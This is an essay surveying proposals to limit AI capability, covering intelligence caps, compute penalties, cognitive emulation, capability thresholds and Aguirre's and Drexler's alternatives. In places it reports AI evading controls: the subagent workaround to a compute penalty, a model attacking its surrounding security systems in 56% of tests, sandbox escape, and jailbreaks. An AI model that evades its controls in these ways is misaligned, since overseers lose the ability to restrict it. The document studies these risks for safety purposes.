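Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that counting operations does not give a sound limit. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and it may not perform them efficiently. An AGI with better algorithms could think faster or better than a person while using fewer operations, and researchers can keep improving the algorithms after the limit is set. To be sure the AI works more slowly than people, developers would also have to specify its structure and algorithms precisely.

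Designers would also need to know exactly what people can do, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that writing this down is as hard as building human-level AI. With a complete description of which questions a person can answer in a given time and what the answers would probably be, a programmer could build a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by asking questions. Producing the description must therefore be at least as hard as building such a machine. Trazzi and Yampolskiy treat the general form of the test as equivalent to every problem that humans can solve.

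A developer who doesn't know precisely where human ability ends can't set an exact cap but can still choose a limit that is clearly below it, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy roughly do with storage. Such a limit makes the AI less useful. They concede that a machine under such heavy constraints may not have general intelligence. If it did, it would be an average thinker with a tiny memory and a poor sense of how long things take, so it would be unlikely to solve a research problem that has defeated human experts.

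The design applies only to an AGI that copies the brain with neural networks, because a more abstract kind of AI would use computing resources so differently that human limits would mean little. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult and may even conflict with keeping the AI open to correction by people. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also say that nobody could turn this AGI into a safe superintelligence.

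The 2020 paper leaves out the rule against self-modification, the biases and the claim about manipulation. It calls instead for researchers to build a single collection of data on human limits, because many tasks have no standard measurements.

In the same year, Yampolskiy and two co-authors compared artificial stupidity with a rival approach called "eternal creativity". Aliman and colleagues distinguish systems mainly by whether they can consciously create and understand explanations. Nobody can predict what a system with this ability will come up with, however intelligent it is, so lowering its intelligence would not make it predictable. The rival approach is to enhance the abilities of both people and machines. But a cap does not depend on predicting an AI's ideas, just as people can lock a scientist out of a laboratory without predicting what the scientist would discover there.

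### The least powerful genie

Trazzi and Yampolskiy have to decide in advance how much computing power is safe. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post from 2015 or earlier, proposes letting the task determine the amount. It considers giving an AI slower processors or less memory, but notes that nobody knows how much would be enough to solve a problem or where dangerous superintelligence begins. One solution is to run the AI repeatedly, with slightly more computing power each time, until it succeeds. The post favors adding a penalty for computation to the AI's goal, so that the AI has a reason to be no more intelligent than the task requires.

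Suppose the task is to find a plan for collecting 10,080 paperclips. A second AI, which only makes predictions, estimates how likely each plan is to succeed. An AI that simply wanted the most reliable plan might make itself thousands of times more intelligent than people and take over the world to reach 99.99%. The "genie" has a different goal:

minimise the computing time spent finding a plan, provided that the plan has at least a 90% chance of success

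The AI stops as soon as it has a plan that is good enough. The number of paperclips has to be fixed, since "as many as possible" would give it no stopping point. With only a fixed number, the AI might still make thousands of spare paperclips and build elaborate sensors in case it had miscounted. The 90% threshold removes the reason to do this. Another suggestion is to penalise long plans, to discourage complicated ones.

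The author worries in particular that the AI could output a slightly modified copy of its own code, without the penalty, and leave the copy to collect the paperclips. The penalty applies only to the AI's own thinking, so handing the work to a more powerful AI could incur the smallest penalty. One reader recognised this as the "subagent problem", a familiar difficulty with plans to restrict an AI. The author replies that the plan would also have to find a computer for the copy and make the copy care about paperclips, which takes extra work. A penalty on length would discourage the AI from including the code, and developers might be able to stop the AI from reading its own code.

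Another reader asked why plans that are quick to find should be safe. The author replied that a less powerful intelligence could have thought of them, and that superintelligence is dangerous because it is far more powerful than people. This reasonably answers the fear of exotic technology, but many harmful plans are simple, such as stealing the paperclips from a warehouse. The author acknowledges that the method does not guarantee safety and that the AI would still exploit any loophole in the task.

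The predictor is another weak point because it has unlimited resources. Some readers feared that it might convert the Earth into computing equipment to improve its forecasts. The author thinks a pure predictor would have no reason to act, and adds that the genie could use its own probability estimates instead of the predictor's. But the genie would then judge for itself when its plan was good enough.

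The main attraction of the idea is that nobody has to define human level, but this also means it sets no ceiling on the AI's intelligence. Collecting 10,080 paperclips requires little intelligence, but solving alignment might require far more than any human has. The idea also works only for tasks with a test that a plan can pass or fail, and alignment as a whole has no such test. Developers could also get the penalty wrong because it is part of the AI's own goal, just as they could with a built-in willingness to sleep.

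### Copying how people think

An AI with the storage and speed of a brain could still have a very inhuman mix of abilities. Conjecture, a London company co-founded by the AI researcher Connor Leahy, proposed in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) to deal with this by copying human reasoning, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." Its stated goal was to build systems whose abilities people can reliably predict and limit, rather than fully aligned AGIs.

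Conjecture wants each part of a system to carry out a step of reasoning that a person would recognise, but it does not want to simulate neurons. A neural network or ordinary software can carry out each step. Conjecture uses the term "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone understanding how, and wants to use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it is. Similarly, programmers using the language Rust can mark the sections of a program that lack the language's usual safety guarantees.

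The expected benefit is that such a system would fail in human ways. Societies have long experience of people who make mistakes, get greedy or lie, and laws assume roughly human abilities. Conjecture claims only that human failures are familiar, not that people are inherently safe. As a test, it says an organisation should be able to replace its human members with these systems without much change in how it behaves.

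Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published five months later, gives some idea of how such a system would be built. Developers would break a human task into explicit steps, build a specific module for each, and use language models sparingly. A person would stay involved, and there would be no autonomous agents. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* describes a possible design in which a central planner is deliberately not trained on computer code. When the planner needs a program, it would have to write a request in plain English, and a person or a separate specialised model would build the program. Anyone could read the request and check the result against it.

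Cognitive emulation aims more directly at a human pattern of abilities than a memory limit does, but it is unclear whether anyone can build it. Readers of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* repeatedly asked for a concrete research path, but the company had said it would withhold most technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI. Conjecture also admits that much of human intuition is still "Magic", its term for processes we don't understand. That is a serious problem for a genius-level version, because much of a great scientist's ability lies in sensing which idea is worth pursuing, and nobody knows how to write that down as steps.

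Some readers doubted that the method could compete with ordinary AI training. Conjecture accepts that the method is slower and compares it with Deep Blue, a chess program that needed extensive specialised human work and was much weaker than the later AlphaZero. Another reader pointed to how badly some corporations behave and questioned whether human-level systems are safe even when they are made up of people.

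A system that reasons like a person might not stay at human level. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes Leahy as expecting that someone could make such a system superhuman just by "changing variables", with fatal results. Safety therefore depends on a careful user and on keeping the system away from everyone else. The response argues that this probably would not last, because the system's existence would encourage others to copy it with less caution. Conjecture says that its systems would not prevent deliberate misuse.

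### Knowledge in language models

Developers of today's leading AI systems have taken nearly the opposite approach. They train language models on much of the world's public text, so the models learn about far more subjects than any person could study. *From artificial to organic* (2025) attributes the abilities of current AI to patterns in massive datasets that people created and selected. A model does not keep a perfect copy of its training data, but it already has the breadth of knowledge that Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to prevent when they ruled out an offline Wikipedia.

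The models are also too large for the storage limit. One with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 200 gigabytes if each parameter uses 16 bits. That is 20 times the 10 Gb limit, even if "Gb" means gigabytes, but less than a five-hundredth of the upper estimate for the brain. A developer also couldn't meet the limit by deleting encyclopedic knowledge from the finished model, because the same training produces both its knowledge and its ability to reason.

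## The objection that there is no human level to stop at

The main objection to the cap is that an AI may never pass through human level as it improves, in which case a developer can't stop it there. The order of tasks from easiest to hardest is very different for people and machines. An AI of middling power can therefore do some tasks that no human can, while still failing at some that a small child does without thinking. Making the AI more powerful lets it do more tasks, but it never reaches a point where it can do what people can do and nothing more.

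### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec saw this mismatch in his own field. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls that by 1965 computers were proving theorems, solving calculus problems and playing good games of checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers and were shocked by the results. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often did much worse than a six-month-old baby.

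By 1991, two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but a person had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces on an ordinary board was still complex and unreliable. Moravec estimated that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Someone who tested such a computer only on chess could have called it human-level.

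Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are easy for computers, and vice versa. Moravec attributes this to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. The kind of reasoning used in chess may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. We didn't notice because, until recently, we had no competition. We also don't admire people for walking across a room, because almost everyone can do it.

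*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a later image of Moravec's, which compares computing power to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess is in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. The image also illustrates the objection. Because the land is uneven, some abilities are deep under water while others are still dry. By the time the water covers the highest peak, AI is far above human level at everything else.

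### Two lists that do not match

Moravec's paradox may be false as he stated it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers would have to rate how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and the answer would depend on the sample. He argues that AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, because those are dull, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they are not making progress on those. That leaves tasks like playing soccer, which people find easier, and searching the web, which is easier for machines. Anyone who looks only at those will conclude that people and machines have opposite strengths.

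The paradox is also a poor predictor of AI progress. Computer vision used to be a standard example of a problem that was easy for people and hard for machines, until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. The programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed domains with fixed rules, whereas reasoning about law or medicine requires a lot of knowledge about the world.

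A LessWrong post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, suggests a weaker version, in which difficulty for humans and difficulty for computers are "just not particularly aligned at all". That is enough to support the objection to the cap. An AI will miss human level if a few important tasks are much easier for machines and a few others are much easier for people, however many tasks are equally hard for both. Narayanan's own examples include both kinds. His criticism does show that developers can't assume they know which abilities will advance fastest. A cap designed for an AI that reasons brilliantly but can't pick up a cup might be useless if robotics has a breakthrough like the one in vision.

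In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, tried to fix the evolutionary explanation. He noted that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He concluded that a skill's age isn't enough to make it hard for computers, and that the skill must also have been highly valuable for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions.

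Erdil also tries to explain why people misjudge difficulty. He thinks we consider a task easy if everybody does it about equally well. People differ little in muscle control, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, so mathematics looks harder. He suggests that a large gap between typical and excellent performers, given equal practice, is one rough sign that AI will master a task early. He admits that his account is speculative.

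If Erdil is right, this is a particular problem for a genius-level cap. We call people geniuses when they are far ahead of others at something like mathematics or composing music, where ability varies widely, and he expects AI to advance early in those areas. An AI could therefore surpass Newton at mathematics while still being much worse than an average plumber at fixing a sink, and a developer waiting for an all-round genius would stop too late.

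### Whether human intelligence is general

Human level might still be a natural place to stop if general intelligence existed and people had it. An AI would then reach human level when it acquired general intelligence, even if it was still clumsy.

Yampolskiy, who also co-wrote the papers on artificial stupidity, argues that people do not have general intelligence. He imagines a company announcing an AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that its AI is human-level, since most people can't do those things either. We would think such a machine was broken, which suggests that people who ask for human-level AI usually want something better than a human in many ways.

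He argues that an agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Other agents can learn some tasks that no human can, so he concludes that humans are not general.

For the second premise, Yampolskiy borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose a surgeon cuts your optic nerve and inserts a device that connects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches your brain, but your visual cortex has mostly local connections, which suit an image whose neighbouring points arrive side by side. LeCun says you would never learn to see as well as before, even if the surgeon had done this when you were a baby. A program that makes no assumptions about which inputs are neighbours would learn equally well with or without the scrambling. Yampolskiy also gives real cases, such as software that can tell from a picture of someone's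 retina whether they smoke. A later version of the paper, *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who suggested there might be thoughts we cannot think, just as there are smells only dogs can smell.

The conclusion depends heavily on a very demanding definition of "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which LeCun co-wrote, agrees that humans are specialised but argues that nobody could build a machine that is good at everything, because resources are finite and each task uses some of them. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could get round this limit by holding many specialised algorithms and choosing between them.

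*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by comparison with other humans, who are bad at it. A programmer can now fairly easily write a program that plays far better than he does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

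The chess example is a problem for a cap's supporters regardless of who is using the word "general" correctly, because it shows that the best human performance can be well below what is easy for a machine. There is no reason for an AI's progress at chess to slow down near Carlsen's level. Developers would have to hold the AI there deliberately, and do the same for every other task at which the best humans are weak.

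### Intelligence without a ladder

In his essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding editor of Wired, rejects the idea that minds have levels. He criticizes people for picturing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals near the bottom, a genius further up and AI climbing past both. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but we don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than us.

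Kelly infers that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. If so, "no smarter than a human" is meaningless too, and so is the cap. He wanted to show that fears of superhuman AI are a myth, but the same premise can support the opposite conclusion, since without a single scale of intelligence there is no level below which an AI is safe.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes comparison meaningless. Center field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, but every major league center fielder is much better at the position than the blogger because they are much better at every one of those skills. Similarly, an AI that beat all humans at every mental skill would clearly be smarter than humans.

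This is right, and it refutes Kelly's stronger claim. But it gives an answer only when one side is better at everything, which is rare across many skills. Suppose two minds take tests of ten unrelated abilities, and each is equally likely to win any given test. The chance that one wins all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. In the other 99.8% of cases, neither is smarter in the blogger's sense. Human abilities tend to go together, so one person will beat another on all ten tests more often than that. Princeton CITP expects machines to pass us gradually, in more and more abilities, and a cap would have to apply during that long period, when neither side is better at everything.

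### Human level and danger

Even a precise definition of human level would help little if danger began somewhere else. Ben Millwood's *When "human-level" is the wrong threshold for AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that human level is only a proxy for the thresholds that matter, and that it becomes a worse proxy as AI gets closer to them. These thresholds include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to threaten a takeover. An AI might reach either one while still worse than people at many other things.

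Millwood supports this with the history of game-playing programs. The first chess program to beat the best humans probably had worse intuition than a grandmaster, but it won by searching many more moves. Go programs that could beat the best players had a blind spot that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Both kinds of program won without a skill that had looked essential. So an AI's inability to do something is reassuring only if the AI would need that ability to do harm and has no other way to get the same result.

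Yampolskiy similarly says that an AI can be dangerous if it is better than humans in just a few strategic domains. Another LessWrong post, *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, adds that a dangerous AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian.

This undermines part of the case for the cap. The argument that capping an AI's intelligence also caps the harm it can do treats intelligence as one number. If an AI has many abilities, the cap limits harm only if it covers every ability the AI could use to do harm, and capping an overall score doesn't ensure this.

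### Three ways to read the cap

"No smarter than a genius" could be a limit on every ability an AI has, on the average of its abilities, or on its weakest ability. To compare them, let *zᵢ* be an AI's score on ability *i*, in standard deviations above or below the human mean. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the mean, and about one in 44 is more than two above it.) If *L* is the genius line, the three rules are:

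- Every ability: the largest *zᵢ* is at most *L*.
- The average: the mean of all the *zᵢ* is at most *L*.
- The weakest ability: the smallest *zᵢ* is at most *L*.

In an invented example, an AI has five abilities, the genius line is at +4, and no human scores above that line on any of them.

| Ability | AI as built | All five lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | +6 | +4 |
| Using published science | +5 | +3 |
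| Persuading people | +1 | −1 |
| Planning a long project | 0 | −2 |
| Handling objects | −2 | −4 |
| Average | +2 | 0 |

A limit on the weakest ability permits this AI, and would do so even if the first four scores rose to +20, as long as the AI stayed clumsy. Nobody would knowingly choose this as a safety rule, but people apply nearly the same standard when they say that AI can't be human-level yet because it can't fold laundry.

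A limit on the average permits the AI too, although it is better than any human at finding software flaws and at using published science. The developer could even raise all five scores by 2, which would put the top two at +8 and +7 and the average exactly at the limit. The average also depends on which abilities are on the list. Adding five more physical tasks on which the AI scored −4 would lower its average from +2 to −1, although the AI would be just as dangerous.

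Only a limit on every ability would remove the two superhuman scores. If the developer has a single control that moves all the abilities together, as compute might roughly do, lowering the best score to +4 produces the last column of the table. The AI is then average overall, worse than about 98% of people at planning a long project, and worse than almost everyone at handling objects. With a person in charge, it could still be valuable for finding software flaws, but it could not run an alignment research programme by itself, which is what the cap's supporters wanted it for.

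Less would be lost if the developer could lower only the top two scores to +4, which would leave an average of +1.4. But that would require a separate control for each ability, so it amounts to limiting particular abilities.

The example also simplifies reality in ways that favor the cap. On a true bell curve, about one person in 30,000 would score above +4, so that score is not the human maximum. The forum post that proposed a genius-level AI suggested that alignment might need a one-in-a-hundred-billion person, which corresponds to about +6.7. With the line there, the AI as built would pass all three tests.

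Standard deviations are also a poor unit for some abilities. If people are nearly equal at something, as Erdil thinks they are at muscle control, a robot slightly clumsier than average could score −10. For an ability that no human has, such as telling from a retina whether someone smokes, everyone scores the same, so the standard deviation is zero and the AI's score is undefined. A rule based on human scores can't limit such an ability except by banning it.

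### Replies to the objection

The term "human-level" can be useful even if it is vague. In the discussion under *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, one reader defended it as a term for systems that are neither obviously below people nor obviously above them in broad ability. He suggested a range from the 10th to the 100th percentile of people on the tasks under discussion. By that standard, the programs that play the board game Diplomacy were human-level at it, since they beat many players but not the best.

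This works well for a single task and for loose conversation about the future. It is less helpful for a cap, because a developer has to decide whether to stop in the cases where the answer isn't obvious. The reader also conceded that broadly human-level systems might never exist, since AI might reach superintelligence while always being obviously worse than people in some respects and better in others.

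People are also uneven. Few of us could do research in quantum physics, and a brilliant physicist may be a terrible manager. We still speak of geniuses, and society copes with them. But a person's abilities vary within fairly narrow limits. A chess champion can also walk, talk and recognise faces about as well as anyone else, so other people have a good idea of what to expect. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. That is why a single word like "genius" can usefully describe a person. Nobody has shown that *g* works the same way in machines, and how uneven current systems are has to be measured.

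The most hopeful reply is that AI abilities may become more even across tasks. Princeton CITP leaves open the possibility that separate machine skills will merge into a single ability that outperforms people at nearly everything. Erdil thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, and that the same tasks would be hard for both if natural selection had not favored some skills over others. Better training data and algorithms might then improve AI's weak areas.

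But evening out would make "human level" a definite stopping point only if an AI's weak abilities caught up while its strong ones were still within the human range. In arithmetic and chess, at least, machines left that range long ago. Developers want to improve an AI's weak abilities and have no commercial reason to reduce its strong ones. In the invented example, the AI would become even when its other three scores caught up with +5 and +6, and by then it would be better than any human at everything.

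## The alternative of limiting particular abilities

Since an AI can be dangerous while it is still worse than people at many things, developers could limit only the abilities that could cause serious harm. For example, they might restrict its skill at breaking into computers but not at chess or translation. This avoids having to define "human level", but someone must still decide which abilities matter, how to measure each, and what to do when an AI turns out to have one.

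### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a stated level of one ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Anthropic built its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, around promises to act at such thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes these promises as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model has enough knowledge of biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon, Anthropic must add stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model. The developer has to keep testing its models, but it doesn't have to predict when one will reach the threshold.

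A capability threshold is less strict than a genius-level cap. The cap would forbid any AI above that level, whereas a developer whose model passes a threshold can still release it once the safeguards are ready. One company's threshold also does not bind its competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* therefore includes a separate table of thresholds that the company recommends for the whole industry.

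OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and has two levels for cyberattacks. The lower one, "High", covers a model that can write a working remote attack on a well-defended system using a flaw nobody has reported (a "zero-day"). As OpenAI explains in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, it also covers a model that can meaningfully help with a stealthy intrusion into a company or an industrial plant. A model reaches the higher level, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions that OpenAI gives in *Path to Astra* (2026):

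- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The Critical threshold differs from the High threshold largely in requiring more breadth and independence, so it already measures a combination of skill and autonomy.

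### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them, which made Astra the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the result was hard to interpret because Astra might have seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on it, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. Irregular, an outside security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation,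 gave Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and then prepared to release it with restrictions. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cyber functions, followed by more people who defend computer systems. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a set of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other software monitors for misuse and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that false alarms could interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

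These measures limit who can use Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but they don't reduce the ability itself. That is a sensible defence against criminals but does little if the model itself misbehaves. OpenAI treats misbehaviour as a separate danger and relies on alignment training and monitoring to address it. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement in behaviour, but a developer who lets a model keep a dangerous ability still has to trust the model's aims, or at least the systems monitoring it. Capability control was meant to reduce the need for that trust.

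### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic used to define CB-2 by how much a model could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The newer definition requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, although the new wording sounds harder to meet.

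In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It applied CB-1 as a precaution because it judged Opus 5.5 to be about as capable as earlier models it had already treated this way (Anthropic, 2026). In its summary of the related model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold.

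For CB-2, Anthropic relied partly on experts who probed Opus 5.5 for weaknesses. They found that it struggled to come up with new ideas and sometimes misrepresented papers because it had relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that a user without expertise would miss. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. Even so, the company restricts access to the model for some biology research, including work with both good and harmful uses.

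Judgements like this take a lot of experts' time. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the same finding for Mythos 5.1, notes that the finding depends on labour-intensive tests. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. This is a problem for Anthropic, which released at least five models between July and early October. For one of them, the small Claude Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests in this area.

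### Measuring one ability

Cyberattacks are easier to test than weapons research, because a tester can build an artificial network and see whether a model gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, does this. It also has a suite of 95 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had 68.6%. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025.

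A real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts days or weeks, so UK AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Neither completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. Both models are older than Astra.

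The simulated network had no defenders and no security monitoring, so these results probably overstate what the models could do against a well-run company. They may also understate it, because the models got further when the institute let them use more computation, and The Decoder reports that even the best models' performance had not levelled off. A threshold for this ability would therefore have to specify how much computation to use in the test, since the same model could pass or fail depending on the amount.

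### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers could also try to prevent a model from gaining a dangerous ability by removing certain documents from its training data or by not training it on tasks that would develop the ability. Unlike a rule about access, this would still help if someone stole the model.

Some evidence suggests that selective training can work. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes that Opus 5 is comparable to Anthropic's larger models on many evaluations but weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, and attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. If that is right, a developer can limit a few abilities without limiting the whole model. But Opus 5 was not a controlled experiment. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training included the dangerous material.

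Judging by Anthropic's own figures, any effect appears to have been limited. Opus 5 scored 42.4% on a test of designing new proteins, slightly above the 40.4% of the more specialised Mythos 5, and the two scored almost the same at choosing which designs to test in a laboratory. Protein design has many harmless uses, so Anthropic may never have wanted to suppress it. Still, Anthropic released Opus 5 with CB-1 protections, so it did not treat the model as safe in this area, despite whatever it had left out.

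A missing document is also less of an obstacle to a model that can browse the web or knows enough ordinary chemistry to work out part of what was missing. A developer could remove the ordinary chemistry too, but that would make the model less useful to chemists.

### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, would rather limit the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with all three act independently, handle a wide range of tasks and do them very well, and he thinks they pose the most acute risks. He would let developers build systems with any two of these properties, although he expects those to need careful management.

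A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be general and autonomous but have only modest abilities, and a highly intelligent system that only answers questions lacks autonomy. Aguirre calls systems like these "Tool AI" and argues that they could provide nearly everything people want from AGI.

He would use the law to steer companies towards them. Developers of a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm it did even if nobody could prove they were at fault. In some cases, executives would be personally and even criminally liable. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had good enough guarantees of safety. Courts could also order a dangerous project to stop. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could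 make it controllable. He also wants licensing, because lawsuits are a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

Limits on compute would support all this. He proposes two, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on numbers):

- at most 10²⁷ FLOP in total to produce any output of a model, including the compute used to train it
- at most 10²⁰ FLOP per second while the model is running

When he proposed the first limit, no AI had used that much compute. The second would restrict speed, which a cap on the quality of an AI's thinking doesn't do. It would still permit the processing power of a thousand human brains, based on Trazzi and Yampolskiy's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for one brain. Developers would also have to report much smaller systems, starting at 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

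Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the limits through hardware, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. A chip could block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence.

He concedes that compute is a rough proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent a disruptive AGI. He mainly wants the limit as a barrier to runaway superintelligence. Better algorithms would also weaken it. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years (2.5⁵ is about 98), so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

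Aguirre admits in *Keep the Future Human* that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a short program could repeatedly ask a question-answering system what to do next and then do it. Aguirre suggests weakening such a system's ability to plan, or designing it to avoid answering questions about what to do.

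His rule also needs an exception for an AI with expert knowledge of virology, which could be very dangerous even if it were narrow and passive. He thinks regulators should probably put such an AI in a stricter category. That category would limit one particular ability, so his proposal would have to work alongside capability thresholds.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can get the benefits of superintelligence without a single general agent. He starts from how people develop AI and use it to perform tasks, such as translating a text, rather than from researchers' usual picture of superintelligence as one mind with its own goals. As developers automate more tasks, they could eventually offer a service for almost every task, and some of those services could be far better than any human at their tasks.

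One of the services would be developing new services, so the collection as a whole could be general even if its parts were specialised. When somebody needed something new, existing services would help build a system to do it. AI could also speed up AI research in this way, so very fast progress would not require an agent that rewrites itself. In Drexler's model, agents are one kind of product among many, and developers can decide whether to build them.

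Drexler would limit each service's purpose, but doesn't think this requires limiting its knowledge. A translation system can benefit from broad knowledge of the world and still only translate. He therefore rejects the assumption that extensive knowledge is dangerous by itself, which underlies an encyclopedia ban like Trazzi and Yampolskiy's. He also argues that people could use some services to check others, and could readily prevent collusion among the services.

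Drexler doesn't claim that this solves the control problem. Powerful services could help criminals, and they could make it easier for someone to build the dangerous agent that he considers unnecessary. He also says that researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. If someone connected enough of them and let them run without human decisions, the result would have all three of Aguirre's properties.

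Leading developers have since moved away from separate services. Anthropic and OpenAI sell general models that can browse the web, write software and carry out long tasks, so the same model can do both translation and security research. Drexler's proposal is still possible, but people would now have to choose it over existing products.

### What a list of abilities can miss

Limiting particular abilities restricts only the ones that someone has thought to list. Developers watch closely for AI that could help with weapons and cyberattacks because experts have thought about those dangers for years, but an AI might do harm through some other skill, perhaps one that no human has.

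Defenders can answer that people can add to a list as they learn more. Aguirre has a stronger answer, which is to put the burden of proof on developers. Under his licensing system, they would have to make a case that a powerful general model was safe, and regulators would look more closely as its general capability increased, without having to identify the dangerous ability first. But developers would still have to think of that ability to test for it, so this only reduces the problem.

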